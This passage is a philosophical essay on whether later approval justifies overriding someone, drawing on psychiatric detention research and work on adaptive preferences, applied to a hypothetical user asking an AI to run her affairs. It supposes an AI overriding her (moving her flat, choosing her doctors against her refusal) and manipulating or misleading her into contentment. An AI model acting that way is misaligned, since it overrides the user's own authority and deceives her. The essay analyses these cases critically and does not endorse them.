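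### What patients approve of and object to

In-depth interviews with the 59 English patients help explain why they disagreed. Most remembered being unwell before admission and feeling out of control during treatment, whether or not they later approved. Those who approved said they could not recognise at the time that they needed help, and that the hospital had got them treated or stopped them from harming someone. One was a schoolteacher who thought they would have been fired over parents' complaints if they had not been admitted.

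Many of those who disapproved did not deny that they had needed help. One thought that a nurse calling twice a day would have been enough. Some felt that detention had left them permanently less secure, because they now knew that the police could take them from their homes. Another group was ambivalent. They accepted that they had needed treatment but suspected that a short voluntary stay or care at home might have worked. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether detention met Gerald Dworkin's requirement to use the least restrictive alternative. Asking people only whether their admission was right would not reveal this.

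Reviews of interview studies are more negative than the surveys. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment* (Bartl, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies published since 2018. Eighteen papers included accounts of fear, distress or confusion at being detained, and seven included accounts of appreciating or accepting the admission. Some people accepted it to avoid conflict or further coercion, so their acceptance wasn't really endorsement. One person quoted in the review could see, looking back, why detention had been necessary but not "why it was such a needlessly unpleasant experience".

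Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, searched much more widely and found 291 interview-based and similar studies. Of these, 279 reported at least one negative experience and 167 at least one positive one. These numbers do not show how many patients approved, because one patient's remark was enough for a study to count. It is more useful to compare studies that interviewed patients during an involuntary admission with studies that interviewed them afterwards. If people generally come to approve, the second group should contain more positive experiences. The difference was only 2.5%, though mixed experiences were more common in the second group.

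Richter (2024), in *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry Can Hardly Be Justified in Principle Any Longer*, uses the endorsement test to argue against coercion in psychiatry. According to Richter, ethical guidelines such as those of the German Ethics Council require patients to consent to a coercive measure afterwards, but the vast majority do not think it was good for them. In the European survey, by contrast, most patients approved of their admission after three months. The two findings may be compatible, because Richter relies on reviews of how patients experienced coercion, and someone can find restraint humiliating and still think that going to hospital was right. If the guidelines require consent to the coercion itself, approval of the admission does not meet them.

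### What later approval says about the earlier refusal

Suppose that half the patients who refused treatment later approve of having received it. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1993 article that Gardner and colleagues quote, argued that this would suggest doctors had been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal", though it would not remove the force of the earlier refusals. On this reading, later approval is evidence about how far to trust refusals made in a certain condition, not late permission, so Wertheimer avoids Van De Veer's puzzle about how consent can act backwards.

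The reading also fits Gardner and colleagues' finding that patients who came to think they had needed hospital went on feeling coerced, since a refusal that deserves less weight still deserves some. But Wertheimer speaks of a "reasonable number" of patients coming to approve, and the quoted passage gives no figure. Readers might disagree about whether the 39% of involuntary patients who changed their minds in the American study is a reasonable number. And a figure for the whole group supports a policy better than it supports any single decision, because the patients who never approve had their refusals discounted too.

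Gardner and colleagues could not check whether patients approved more often of justified admissions than of mistaken ones, because they could not tell which admissions were clinical errors. A smaller study at a London hospital came closer to making this comparison. Researchers asked patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about treatment on admission whether doctors had made the right decisions for them, up to a month later. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes, compared with 20 (41%) of the 49 who had not regained it and could answer.

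If we treat regaining capacity as a sign that the override was right, approval was about twice as likely after a right override as after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, a patient's approval would then raise the probability that the override was right from 50% to about 67%. Even that may be too high, because some patients would have recovered without treatment. The capacity test also assesses whether patients appreciate information about their own illness, so those who still rejected the doctors' view may have been more likely to fail it.

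All these studies recruited people who had gone into hospital. None asked people who had refused and stayed at home whether they were glad doctors had left them alone. If most of them were, that would suggest that people tend to approve of either outcome once it has happened. Some patients may also have come to accept a detention they could no longer change.

### Authorising an override in advance

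Some patients ask doctors in advance to override them. In a *self-binding directive*, a person who is well tells clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. The document is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Latin name for Odysseus. Like his orders to his crew, it relies on consent given in advance, so the doctors do not have to predict whether the patient will thank them later.

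*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) thought self-binding directives were a good idea and 90 (10%) did not. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 463 supporters, 89% of whom said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter who already had such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

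Opponents often disputed that view of illness. Of the 65 whose reasons the researchers analysed, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and one described mania as a happy and productive time. Others worried that a directive would go out of date. One, whose family was controlling, found the idea of a permanent commitment daunting.

The 77% probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only about 6% of the charity's mailing list completed the survey, including carers, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. About a third of those who gave reasons had ever been detained, so most were judging something they had not experienced. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% against 25%), which counts against the idea that only people without that experience approve.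 But the survey measured approval in advance, and there is almost no evidence on whether people still approve after doctors have enforced their directive. Owen and Stephenson, who published the first case report of someone using a directive, say that evidence on how directives work in practice is scarce.

### What carries over to an AI that declines

None of these approval rates can be used to predict what Mara would later think. The patients were ill and had mostly refused help, and other people used force or the threat of it to make them accept. Mara is well and is asking for help, and an AI that declines leaves her where she was. Many of the patients who approved had recovered and could see that illness had impaired their judgment. Mara would have no such recovery if the AI declined. She may learn that she can manage her money, but that would not show that she was incapable of deciding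 when she asked.

Wertheimer's argument does not transfer easily either. It gives doctors a reason to discount refusals made in acute illness, because many people who make them later disown them. To discount Mara's request, an AI would need similar evidence about requests from competent people who are tired of running their own affairs. Support for self-binding directives doesn't provide it, because most supporters seemed to assume that doctors would overrule them only when illness had impaired their ability to decide. A directive would be a better model if Mara had manic episodes in which she spent her savings, and asked the AI to block large payments during them, but her actual request has no such trigger and no end date.

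The evidence is more relevant to an AI that takes over more than she offered, for instance by choosing her doctors after she has said no, because she would then be overridden as the patients were. Many of the patients disapproved even though doctors had judged them seriously ill, and the AI would not have that justification for ignoring her refusal.

Being relieved of decisions can feel like care. One patient quoted in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* compared the hospital to a mother who takes over when you have nothing left, and said "I was relieved of the responsibility." Mara may be hoping for similar relief, which an AI would deny her by declining to take over her decisions. But the patient was describing a crisis, and Mara wants the AI to take over permanently.

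The measurement problems do apply to AI assistants. A company that wanted to know whether people approve of its assistant's refusals would probably survey its current users, but those who resented a refusal most may already have switched to another assistant. The company would have to find those former users, as the hospital researchers tried to do, and compare them with people whose requests the assistant had granted. It should also ask people separately whether the refusal was right and whether the assistant treated them well. A year later, Mara might agree that she was better off keeping control of her money but still be annoyed that the AI lectured her.

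## Is the prediction that someone will be glad a reason to act?

Even if a company could predict from survey data exactly which users would come to approve of a refusal, it would still need an argument for acting on that prediction. People often infer "I should do it" from "I'll be glad I did it" in their own lives, and Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks why this inference seems sound in some cases and unsound in others.

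In the sound case, a woman is deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should. In the unsound case, a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows that having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education, and that she would be a better mother later. But she also knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had him. If she concludes that she should conceive now, most people will think she has made a mistake, although her reasoning has the same form.

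Harman sets aside two kinds of case where the mistake is easy to find. Someone's later gladness might be unreasonable, as when a drug makes her ruin her life and feel pleased about it, or misinformed, as when an expedition turns up misleading evidence that convinces her she has made a great discovery. The young mother's gladness would be neither. Being *glad* here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, all things considered, rather than just being in a happy mood, so a parent can be glad even when she is exhausted.

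### Why a later self is not an authority on what to prefer

People who reason in this way seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. Suppose a person reasonably believes

1. that she will in future reasonably prefer that p be true, and
2. that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

Then she should prefer now that p be true.

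The principle looks plausible because a similar one seems right for beliefs. Suppose Mara knows that when she reads her bank statement tomorrow, she will have good reason to be 90% confident that she has overspent. It would be odd for her to be less confident today, since she will know at least as much tomorrow as she does now and can therefore treat her future self as an expert.

Harman thinks the analogy fails because beliefs always have the same aim, truth. Whether Mara overspent in May does not depend on who she later becomes. But what she can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, so it can change even if she learns nothing and her judgment stays the same. After the birth, the young mother loves a particular child who would not have existed if she had waited. She can reasonably prefer that this child exists even if she believes that waiting would have been much better overall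 and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Before she conceives, she has no such child to love, and the reasons for waiting are decisive. The principle is therefore false, because a girl who has decided to conceive meets both of its conditions but should not prefer to conceive now.

Love may not have stopped the mother from seeing which outcome was better. If she does see it, a defender can call her later preference unreasonable only by assuming that people must always prefer what they know to be better. Few parents would accept that they ought to wish for a different child because that child would have made life easier. This matters for the endorsement test because critics usually discount later approval by showing that it is confused, coerced or badly informed. The young mother's approval has none of these faults and still does not support her choice.

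Philip Pettit worried that the example refutes the principle only where love is involved. Harman replies that once a general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe the restricted version. That seems hasty, because the analogy with belief might still hold for someone whose attachments stay the same. But a case from Derek Parfit may be a counterexample that doesn't involve love. On Thursday, a patient would rather have a fairly painful operation on Sunday than a very painful one on Saturday. On Sunday morning she wakes up unable to remember whether she has already had the worse operation, and she hopes that she has, because then it would be over. If her hope is reasonable, as Harman thinks, then what she can reasonably prefer has changed just because time has passed.

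Mara's handover could give her a job, a neighbourhood and friends that she would not otherwise have had, though it won't create a child. Setiya (2016) argues in *Retrospection* that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the bare fact that such reasons exist. This helps explain why what she gains might later matter so much to her. Mara can predict today that any job the AI picks will probably bring her some colleagues she likes. In five years she will know who they are and what they are like, and she can reasonably care more about them than about today's forecast.

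Predicted gladness can still be evidence for what someone should do. In the case of the paper, working is the better way to spend the evening, which explains both why the author should work and why she will be glad that she did. Her predicted gladness is therefore evidence that she should work. Harman thinks this is the usual situation, but gives a partial list of things that can defeat the evidence. The gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last is a particular risk in a permanent handover, because after twenty years Mara may find it hard to identify with a version of herself who chooses her own jobs.

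### When the person would be glad either way

The fourteen-year-old faces a self-validating choice, because she will be glad of whichever option she takes. If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. If she conceives now, she will be glad of that for the same reason. She can therefore conclude both that she should conceive now and that she should not.

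Harman argues that it would be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, however certain she is to love the baby, because her life will go so much better if she waits. Similarly, Mary in Sunstein's example would be content with whichever health plan her employer chose for her, but one plan may suit her health and income much better than the other.

Choosing the option someone would be *more* glad about does not solve the problem either. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is only just coping, and knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. Going by the stronger feeling, she would have a child she knows she should not have, because love produces more intense gladness than prudence does.

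Lenman (2016), in *La Révolution est un bloc?*, gives a gentler example. Among an imaginary people called the Strangers, everyone marries somebody they have never met, and almost everyone comes to love their spouse. A Stranger considering marrying Bertha knows that he will probably love her. That prediction is no reason to choose her, because he would be just as likely to love anyone else he married. Once he has married her, though, his love gives him a strong reason to be glad that he did. The prediction can still give him a reason to marry someone, if he expects to be lonely and regretful on his own.

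### How attachment spreads approval to its causes

When people love what a decision led to, they tend to approve of the decision too. R. Jay Wallace's *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) explains this using two opposed attitudes. *All-in regret* is a settled preference for something in the past to have gone differently. *Affirmation* is a settled preference for it to have happened as it did. Nobody can consistently hold both attitudes towards the same thing, although a person can affirm a decision and still find it painful to remember.

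In *Replies*, Wallace compares affirmation to intention. Someone who intends an end is committed to intending whatever she knows is necessary to achieve it. Similarly, a mother who wholeheartedly affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming the decision to conceive, since she knows the child would not exist without it. The *affirmation dynamic* is this tendency for people to extend their approval from the things they love to the conditions that produced them.

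Bernard Williams had used a similar idea to defend a version of the painter Gauguin, who wrongs his family by leaving them to paint in the South Seas. If Gauguin succeeds, he cannot fundamentally regret leaving, because everything he now cares about depends on it. Williams thought this justified the decision after the fact. Wallace agrees that Gauguin cannot regret leaving but denies that this justifies it, since a person can be unable to regret something and still judge that it was wrong. The affirmation dynamic also applies to events long before a person's own decisions. Most Europeans alive today probably exist only because the two world wars changed who met and married whom. Wallace thinks that people who love their children may thereby be committed to affirming those wars, but their affirmation plainly would not justify the wars.

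Suppose the AI moves Mara to a new flat without asking, and she falls in love with a neighbour. Ten years later someone asks whether she is glad the AI overrode her, and she sincerely says yes. If Wallace is right, her love for the neighbour could by itself explain why she seems to approve of the AI's conduct as well as the outcome, and it would have had the same effect however badly the AI had behaved.

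Lenman doubts that approval has to spread in this way. He imagines rushing out to confront someone who has been selling his teenage son heroin, just before a gas leak blows up the house. He can be glad to be alive and still wish that nobody had sold his son drugs, because he might have left the house for some other reason. In the same way, Mara can wish that she had met her neighbour at a party instead. Wallace agrees that such wishes make sense, but thinks people can also ask what would actually have happened. If Mara loves her neighbour and would never have met him without the override, she probably won't wish that the AI had left her alone, but neither philosopher would treat that as a defence of the AI.

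A better question for Mara is whether the AI should have moved her, *given what it knew at the time*. Lenman discusses a gambler who stakes his life savings, wins, and retires rich. The gambler can be delighted he did it and also think it was horribly stupid, because the odds were terrible. Mara's love for her neighbour may still influence her answer, but she can at least say that she is glad of the move and still criticise the AI.

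### Howard's comparison of futures

Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) extends the problem to acts done to other people. A parent who says "you'll be glad I made you take piano lessons" is claiming only that making the child take them is a morally permissible way to treat that child, not that lessons are the best use of the child's time. So later gladness might help to show what is permissible even if it is a poor guide to what is best.

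Howard's main counterexample is a story about one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns. As an old man, he said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted this approval, perhaps because his own father had done the same to him.

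One could object that the son approved only because of what his father did to him. John Rawls made a similar point about a psychiatrist whose treatment changes a patient's beliefs, so that the patient comes to endorse both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought the endorsement was irrelevant, but Howard thinks he dismissed it too quickly, since the patient may by then have good reasons for approving. She thinks the father's mistake is that he considers only the future in which he breaks his son's legs. Carter's theory has the same gap, since it considers only the consent that would follow the interference.

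Her remedy is to ask what attitude the person would have in each relevant future. She calls the resulting principle *Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret*. Under it, A is justified in acting on B's behalf if A can reasonably predict that B will reasonably be glad of it, and can reasonably conjecture that B would reasonably have regretted it if A had not acted.

The same test works for a person's own choices. It supports working on the paper, because the author would have regretted going to the film. If she had been choosing between the paper and an evening with an old friend, she might well have been glad either way, and the test would not have favoured either choice. No defeater on the partial list has to apply, since neither evening would change who she is or whom she loves. This suggests Howard is right to distrust a prediction of gladness until somebody has compared it with the alternative.

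A person can also regret both options. Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wishes he were out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out, so he can't decide whether to go by predicting how he will feel. For some small decisions, though, how the person will feel later may be all that matters. Howard thinks someone at a karaoke night has reason enough to sing if she will be glad she did and would regret not singing. *Anticipated Emotions and Emotional Valence* defends the opposite view, that the mere prospect of feeling regretful, guilty or proud gives people little or no reason to act. The karaoke case is a fairly good reply, because it is hard to think of any further reason the singer would need.

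Howard acknowledges in a note that the principle does not cover the clown case. The son would be glad whether or not his father broke his legs, so the father cannot predict regret in either future. She condemns the father instead because breaking the boy's legs drastically reduces what he can do with his life, so his later gladness may just be a way of coping with the loss. There would be no such reason to doubt his gladness if his father had left him alone. If only one of the two approvals is reliable, the father should act on that one.

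This view depends heavily on telling reliable approval from mere coping. It also passes over the simplest objection, that the father broke a child's legs. Most people would condemn him even if they were certain that his son's approval was sound, just as Sun condemns the surgeon whose patient loves his new nose. Howard, however, doesn't think the physical injury is the most interesting feature of the case.

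### Mara's two futures in numbers

Suppose the AI can predict how Mara would score each arrangement from 0 to 10 in five years. The scores are invented, and each row shows the scores she would give in one possible future.

| What the AI does | Her later score for the handover | Her later score for keeping control | Her later attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 5 | 4 | Glad that it agreed |
| Declines | 2 | 9 | Glad that it declined |

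Agreeing passes the simple endorsement test because 5 is more than 4, and declining passes because 9 is more than 2. If the AI ought to take any option that passes, it ought both to agree and to decline. An AI that already favored one option could cite the row that supports it and truthfully tell Mara that she would be glad.

Howard's principle prevents this. To justify either option by Mara's predicted approval, the AI would also have to show that she would have regretted the other. On the predictions in the first two rows, she would regret neither the handover nor the refusal, so her approval does not justify either option. That does not make the two equally good. Howard says the same about hearing parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby cochlear implants, if the child would reasonably be glad of either choice. The parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

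Comparing the table's scores across the two futures assumes that both later Maras use the same scale. They may not, since five years of different lives may have given them different values and standards. If they do, two comparisons both imply that the AI should decline. Mara gives keeping control 9 in one future and the handover only 5 in the other, and she prefers what she got by 7 points in the first future and by 1 in the second. But suppose the Mara who handed over her decisions scores cautiously, and that to convert her scores to the other Mara's scale we must replace each score x with 8x − 30. Her 5 becomes a 10 and her 4 becomes a 2. She still prefers the handover, but it now scores 10 against 9 for keeping control, and she prefers it by 8 points, compared with the other Mara's 7-point preference for keeping control. Both comparisons now favor the handover, although neither Mara has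 changed her mind.

Howard avoids the problem by not comparing how glad the different future selves would be. Her principle uses only the order of the two scores within each row, and no such conversion can change that order. Even if the scales did match, the worse choice can lead to the stronger gladness, as the example of the mother of four shows.

Now suppose that after a handover Mara would give it 4, and would give keeping control 6. The second row stays the same.

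| What the AI does | Her later score for the handover | Her later score for keeping control | Her later attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 4 | 6 | Sorry that it agreed |
| Declines | 2 | 9 | Glad that it declined |

Now only declining passes. Mara would be glad if the AI declined and would regret it if the AI agreed, so she prefers keeping control in both futures. The AI can establish this without a common scale, and it satisfies the principle if her attitudes are reasonable.

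The AI must predict both that Mara would be glad of a refusal and that she would regret a handover, and either prediction may be wrong. If it is 80% confident in the first and 70% confident in the second, and the two are independent, it should be only 56% confident that both are true. Howard suggests basing such predictions on the testimony of people who have already lived with each outcome.

A consistent preference could also mislead. Harman considers whether someone could have a *reasonable aversion*, which would make her reasonably regret a choice that was better in every way she should care about. For instance, a handover might make Mara richer and less tired but leave her with a lasting dislike of having been managed. Such a case is hard to make convincing, because if the dislike is reasonable, being managed seems to be one way the handover was worse for her. Harman finds no clear example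 and leaves the question open.

The principle is also limited in scope, because Howard writes about parents, who already have the authority to decide for their children. An AI has no such authority over Mara, so to choose her doctors it would need her permission as well as a prediction that she will be glad. This limit matters less if the AI only declines her request.

With the original scores, the AI still has to decide whether to agree. Mara wants it to now, and how much that should count against what she would later think is a separate question. Sunstein suggests two other approaches when people would be content with either outcome. One is to investigate their welfare directly, which for Mara would mean estimating her debts, health and free time under each arrangement. The other is to look at what well-informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Sugden objects that Sunstein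 and his co-author Richard Thaler shift between two meanings of "better off, as judged by themselves". As Sunstein reports the objection, one meaning covers people who know that they lack self-control, and the other appeals to preferences that people supposedly have beneath their mistakes. The first would fit Mara if she wanted help to stop overspending, because she could then judge the AI's help against her own goal. If she is just tired of deciding, she may have no hidden preference for the AI to discover, and it would have to rely on estimates of her welfare.

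## When is later contentment only an adaptation to lost options?

Suppose the AI agreed to Mara's request, and five years later she says she never wants to manage her own affairs again. Under the endorsement test, this counts in the AI's favour. But she may have stopped wanting control only because she no longer had it, which would make her preference adaptive. Philosophers disagree about why adaptive preferences might be a problem, and some think they often aren't.

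### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise utilitarian theories under which social arrangements are better the more they satisfy people's wants. Under such a theory, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he thought he couldn't have them, so his lack of desire is a weak justification for keeping them from him.

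Elster thinks this change happens behind the fox's back. Wanting what you cannot have is unpleasant, and something like a drive relieves the tension without any decision on your part, an effect that psychologists have looked for in the laboratory. An earlier version of the chapter, in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, separates adaptation from other ways in which Mara could have reached the same answer:

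- Learning. She has lived with both arrangements and knows which suits her.
- Character planning. She noticed that she kept missing her old control and deliberately trained herself to stop, as Stoics and Buddhists advise.
- Manipulation. The AI or its maker set out to make her content. It is not enough that the maker profits from her contentment. Rulers also profit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster thinks the subjects usually resign themselves because frustration is hard to live with.
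- Wishful thinking. She has come to believe, wrongly, that she was always hopeless with money. What changed is her view of the facts, not what she values.
- Precommitment. She wanted the handover from the start and gave up her options for that reason.

Mara's case began as the last of these, because she asked for the handover. But Elster warns that a preference that leads someone to give up options can later depend on not having them. Mara might have changed her mind after a year if she had still thought she could take back control.

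Mara's answer alone does not show which process produced it. One sign is whether her preference survives a return to the old situation. Elster discusses a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might prefer city life once there. If moving back would restore his old preference, he had only got used to wherever he was living, whereas a preference based on something he had learned would usually last. The AI could likewise return Mara's decisions to her for six months and see whether she starts to want them. The test is imperfect, since an addiction can also survive a return. If her preference followed whichever arrangement she was in, there would be little point in consulting it, as with Mary and her health plans.

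Another sign is what Mara says about the two arrangements. Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she lost, so Mara might call budgeting pointless. Character planning aims to raise her opinion of what she still has, so she might instead describe how much she enjoys her free evenings. Mongin (1991) points out that this difference is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Suppose Mara once rated control 6 and the handover 5. The handover leads by 2 points whether she lowers control to 3 or raises the handover to 8. Adding 3 to both scores in the first case gives the scores in the second, so a theory that only tracks her preferences treats the two changes as the same.

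Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a satisfactory line between adaptation and character planning. Adaptation can't be a problem just because it is unconscious, since people rarely decide to want food or sleep. Colburn proposes that adaptation works by *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. This suggests telling Mara that she may have lost interest in control because she had lost control. If she accepts that explanation and still doesn't want control back, her preference doesn't seem to depend on a hidden influence.

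### Was she free to do otherwise?

Elster admits that he has no general definition of an autonomous want, but he proposes a condition for ruling out adaptation: necessity has not shaped someone's want to do something if she knows that she is free to do it and free not to. Mara's wish to leave the AI in charge meets this condition if she knows that it would return her decisions whenever she asked.

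Passing the test removes only one suspicion. She may still be staying out of habit or because the AI talked her into it. Colburn complains that Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing wants with bad origins, and so cannot explain what makes those origins bad.

Failing the condition doesn't prove much either. John Locke imagined a man carried in his sleep into a locked room with someone he longs to talk to. When he wakes, he stays gladly, though he could not have left. Mara, too, might have kept the AI in charge even if she had been able to dismiss it. If the AI refused to return control for four years and relented last month, she is free to dismiss it now but may have formed her preference when she wasn't.

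The word "free" is also ambiguous, since it can mean formal freedom or real ability. Elster sets this difference aside, but it matters a great deal if Mara can take back her accounts by pressing a button but no longer understands them.

Elster tentatively adds that a change in someone's options should not reverse her strict preferences. Mara passes this test for her money, because she preferred the handover before it happened. She would fail it for her doctors if the AI started choosing them against her wishes and she then came to prefer that. Mongin objects that such tests require people to rate options they cannot have. Mara once had little idea what a handover would be like, and after five years she may have little idea what running her own life would be like.

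Contentment can also fall when options improve. A study of American soldiers in the 1940s found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation is that good prospects raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that a real chance of promotion freed the soldiers from adaptive preferences. So if Mara grew restless after the AI offered to let her make her own decisions again, that would not show that the offer had harmed her.

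Adaptation is also a problem for theories of freedom. Isaiah Berlin objected that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, conditioning people to want less would make them freer. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* replies that a person's all-things-considered preferences are still evidence of whether having an option matters to her self-expression. For example, Mara may never want to take her decisions back but still care a great deal about being able to.

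### Contentment under deprivation

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint, which is about autonomy, from the objections of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which are mainly about welfare. People who have little often learn to expect little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live.

One of Sen's examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen regarded widows as a particularly deprived group. In their introduction to the 1982 volume, Sen and Williams similarly note that a person may lack the courage to desire freedom under an oppressive regime.

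Sen and Nussbaum would rather ask about *capabilities*, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes planning one's own life, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others. She describes Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln and did heavier work than the men for less pay. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. On Nussbaum's view, her acceptance doesn't make the pay fair.

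This approach allows people to decline to use a capability. Someone who fasts with a full larder is in a very different position from someone who is starving. Mara would be like the person fasting if she could resume control whenever she liked. But Nussbaum also counts the skills that a capability requires, so Mara could lose the capability if her skills faded after the handover, even if the AI never refused to return control.

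Terlazzo, writing about Nussbaum, calls the idea of adaptive preferences extremely useful but deeply problematic, and argues that an acceptable account must show respect for the people it describes. In 2011, Serene Khader published a revision meant to avoid treating poor women as if they could not think for themselves. She counts a preference as worryingly adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and would probably not have been formed in better ones. One example from this literature is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Khader would have aid workers examine such a preference with the woman herself, who may turn out to be making the best of bad options.

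Mara is unlikely to meet Khader's definition. She was tired but not deprived when she asked, and if she is now healthy, solvent and among friends, the handover seems compatible with a decent life. Nussbaum's list gives more reason for concern because it includes planning one's life.

### The case for taking her at her word

Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. People's preferences routinely depend on their past choices and available options, and someone who keeps chasing what she cannot have will usually do worse than someone who comes to want what she can get. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad by whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it.

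A person can reflect on a very limited life and still endorse it. People also endorse muddled preferences, so not all reflection can count, but requiring full information about every alternative would demand too much. Mara's reflection is further weakened because much of her information comes from the AI.

Bruckner's argument is strongest as advice to Mara herself. If she is deciding today whether to take her affairs back, not wanting to is a good reason not to, however she came to feel that way. But her contentment is weak evidence that the AI was right to agree five years ago if she would have become content with almost anything.

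Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse, and non-disabled people often reply that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes argues that this reply assumes what it is supposed to show, because the only reason to suspect the testimony is a prior belief that disability is bad. Someone who dismisses all contrary testimony as adaptation has made that belief impossible to correct. Many disabled people were also born with their disability, so they never lost a non-disabled body. People do not assume that every woman who is happy to be a woman has merely adapted to being one.

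Barnes can accept that people sometimes adapt to bad conditions. Her argument is that calling the conditions bad requires evidence that doesn't depend on overruling the people who live in them. For the widows Sen discussed, doctors could have provided that evidence by examining their health. It is less clear what the evidence would be in Mara's case, because she now disputes the claim that adults ought to manage their own money.

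People can also get used to something without misjudging it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) cites research on people with permanent colostomies, who report being happier than they had expected and happier than people with temporary ones, but would still prefer not to have a colostomy. In a survey, Mara could similarly say both whether she is content and whether she would rather run her own affairs if she could do it well.

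### When injustice shaped the preference

The second of those questions matters because Enoch counts a preference as adaptive only if the person's ranking of the same options changes. His example is a teenager who ranks composing music first, philosophy second and law third. If she learns that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy, she has only moved to her second choice. Her preference becomes adaptive if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

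Enoch thinks there is something irrational about this, because she was responding to the downsides of wanting to compose and not to anything about composing itself. It is like believing that the number of stars is even because somebody offers you money to believe it. But a preference can be somewhat irrational and still be her own, and adapting is sometimes a very good idea.

Enoch argues that some adaptive preferences are less than fully autonomous because they result from injustice towards the person who holds them. If the fox stops wanting the grapes because they are too high to reach, his new preference is still his own, but it isn't if someone took away grapes he was entitled to. Injustice also explains why the preference of the woman who goes hungry is less than fully autonomous even if she endorses her sacrifice wholeheartedly, since her endorsement may only reflect how deeply she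 is oppressed.

A preference that results from injustice can still be the person's own, depending on how the injustice shaped it. Someone kidnapped and kept for years in a room with a piano may come to love playing it, and that love is hers. How autonomous a preference is also depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person may later make a preference her own even if it wasn't autonomous at first, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

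On this account, an honest handover that Mara asked for is no cause for concern, even if she has adapted to it completely. There would be cause for concern if the AI had lied to her about how badly she managed her money. Enoch says that someone who gave up music after hearing lies about her prospects may not fully consent when she lets a friend take her instruments. Mara's permission for the AI to carry on would be defective in the same way.

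This still doesn't justify forcing her to resume making her own decisions. Enoch holds that injustice weakens one reason for respecting a choice, namely that it expresses the person's own deep commitments. Other reasons remain, including her claim to have the final say over her own life.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers counterexamples. In one, a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency finds that he cannot fight his society's homophobia alone. He reluctantly joins an activist group and comes to prefer acting with others, even if he could now succeed alone. Injustice shaped this preference directly, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. Enoch could perhaps reply that the man has made the preference his own, but the reply depends heavily on that step, which Enoch admits needs more explanation.

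Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. Suppose a society trains women to want caring roles and men to want self-interested ones, and then supplies exactly those roles. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether these preferences are suspect, but on Enoch's account, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is unjust. Lying and breaking promises are wrong whatever Mara later wants, so the circularity doesn't matter if an AI does either. It is a problem when an AI does neither and gently teaches her to want exactly the life it provides.

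### Changing Mara's case

The accounts come apart when the details of the handover change. In every version below, Mara says the same thing after five years.

| Version | Elster: did she adapt to lost options? | Nussbaum: can she still run her own life? | Enoch: did injustice shape her preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can take control back and knows how to use it | No, though it may be habit | Yes | No |
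| She lost the skill | Unclear, since she is free to resume but no longer able | Not until she relearns it | Only if the AI wronged her, for example by misleading her |
| She never had the skill | Not to the handover | No, but the handover did not cause this | Only if someone unjustly kept her from learning |
| The AI removed the option of taking control back | Probably, if she changed her mind afterwards | No | Yes, if the removal changed her mind |
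| She chose in advance to stop caring | No, this is character planning | Only if she kept the option and the skill | Probably not |

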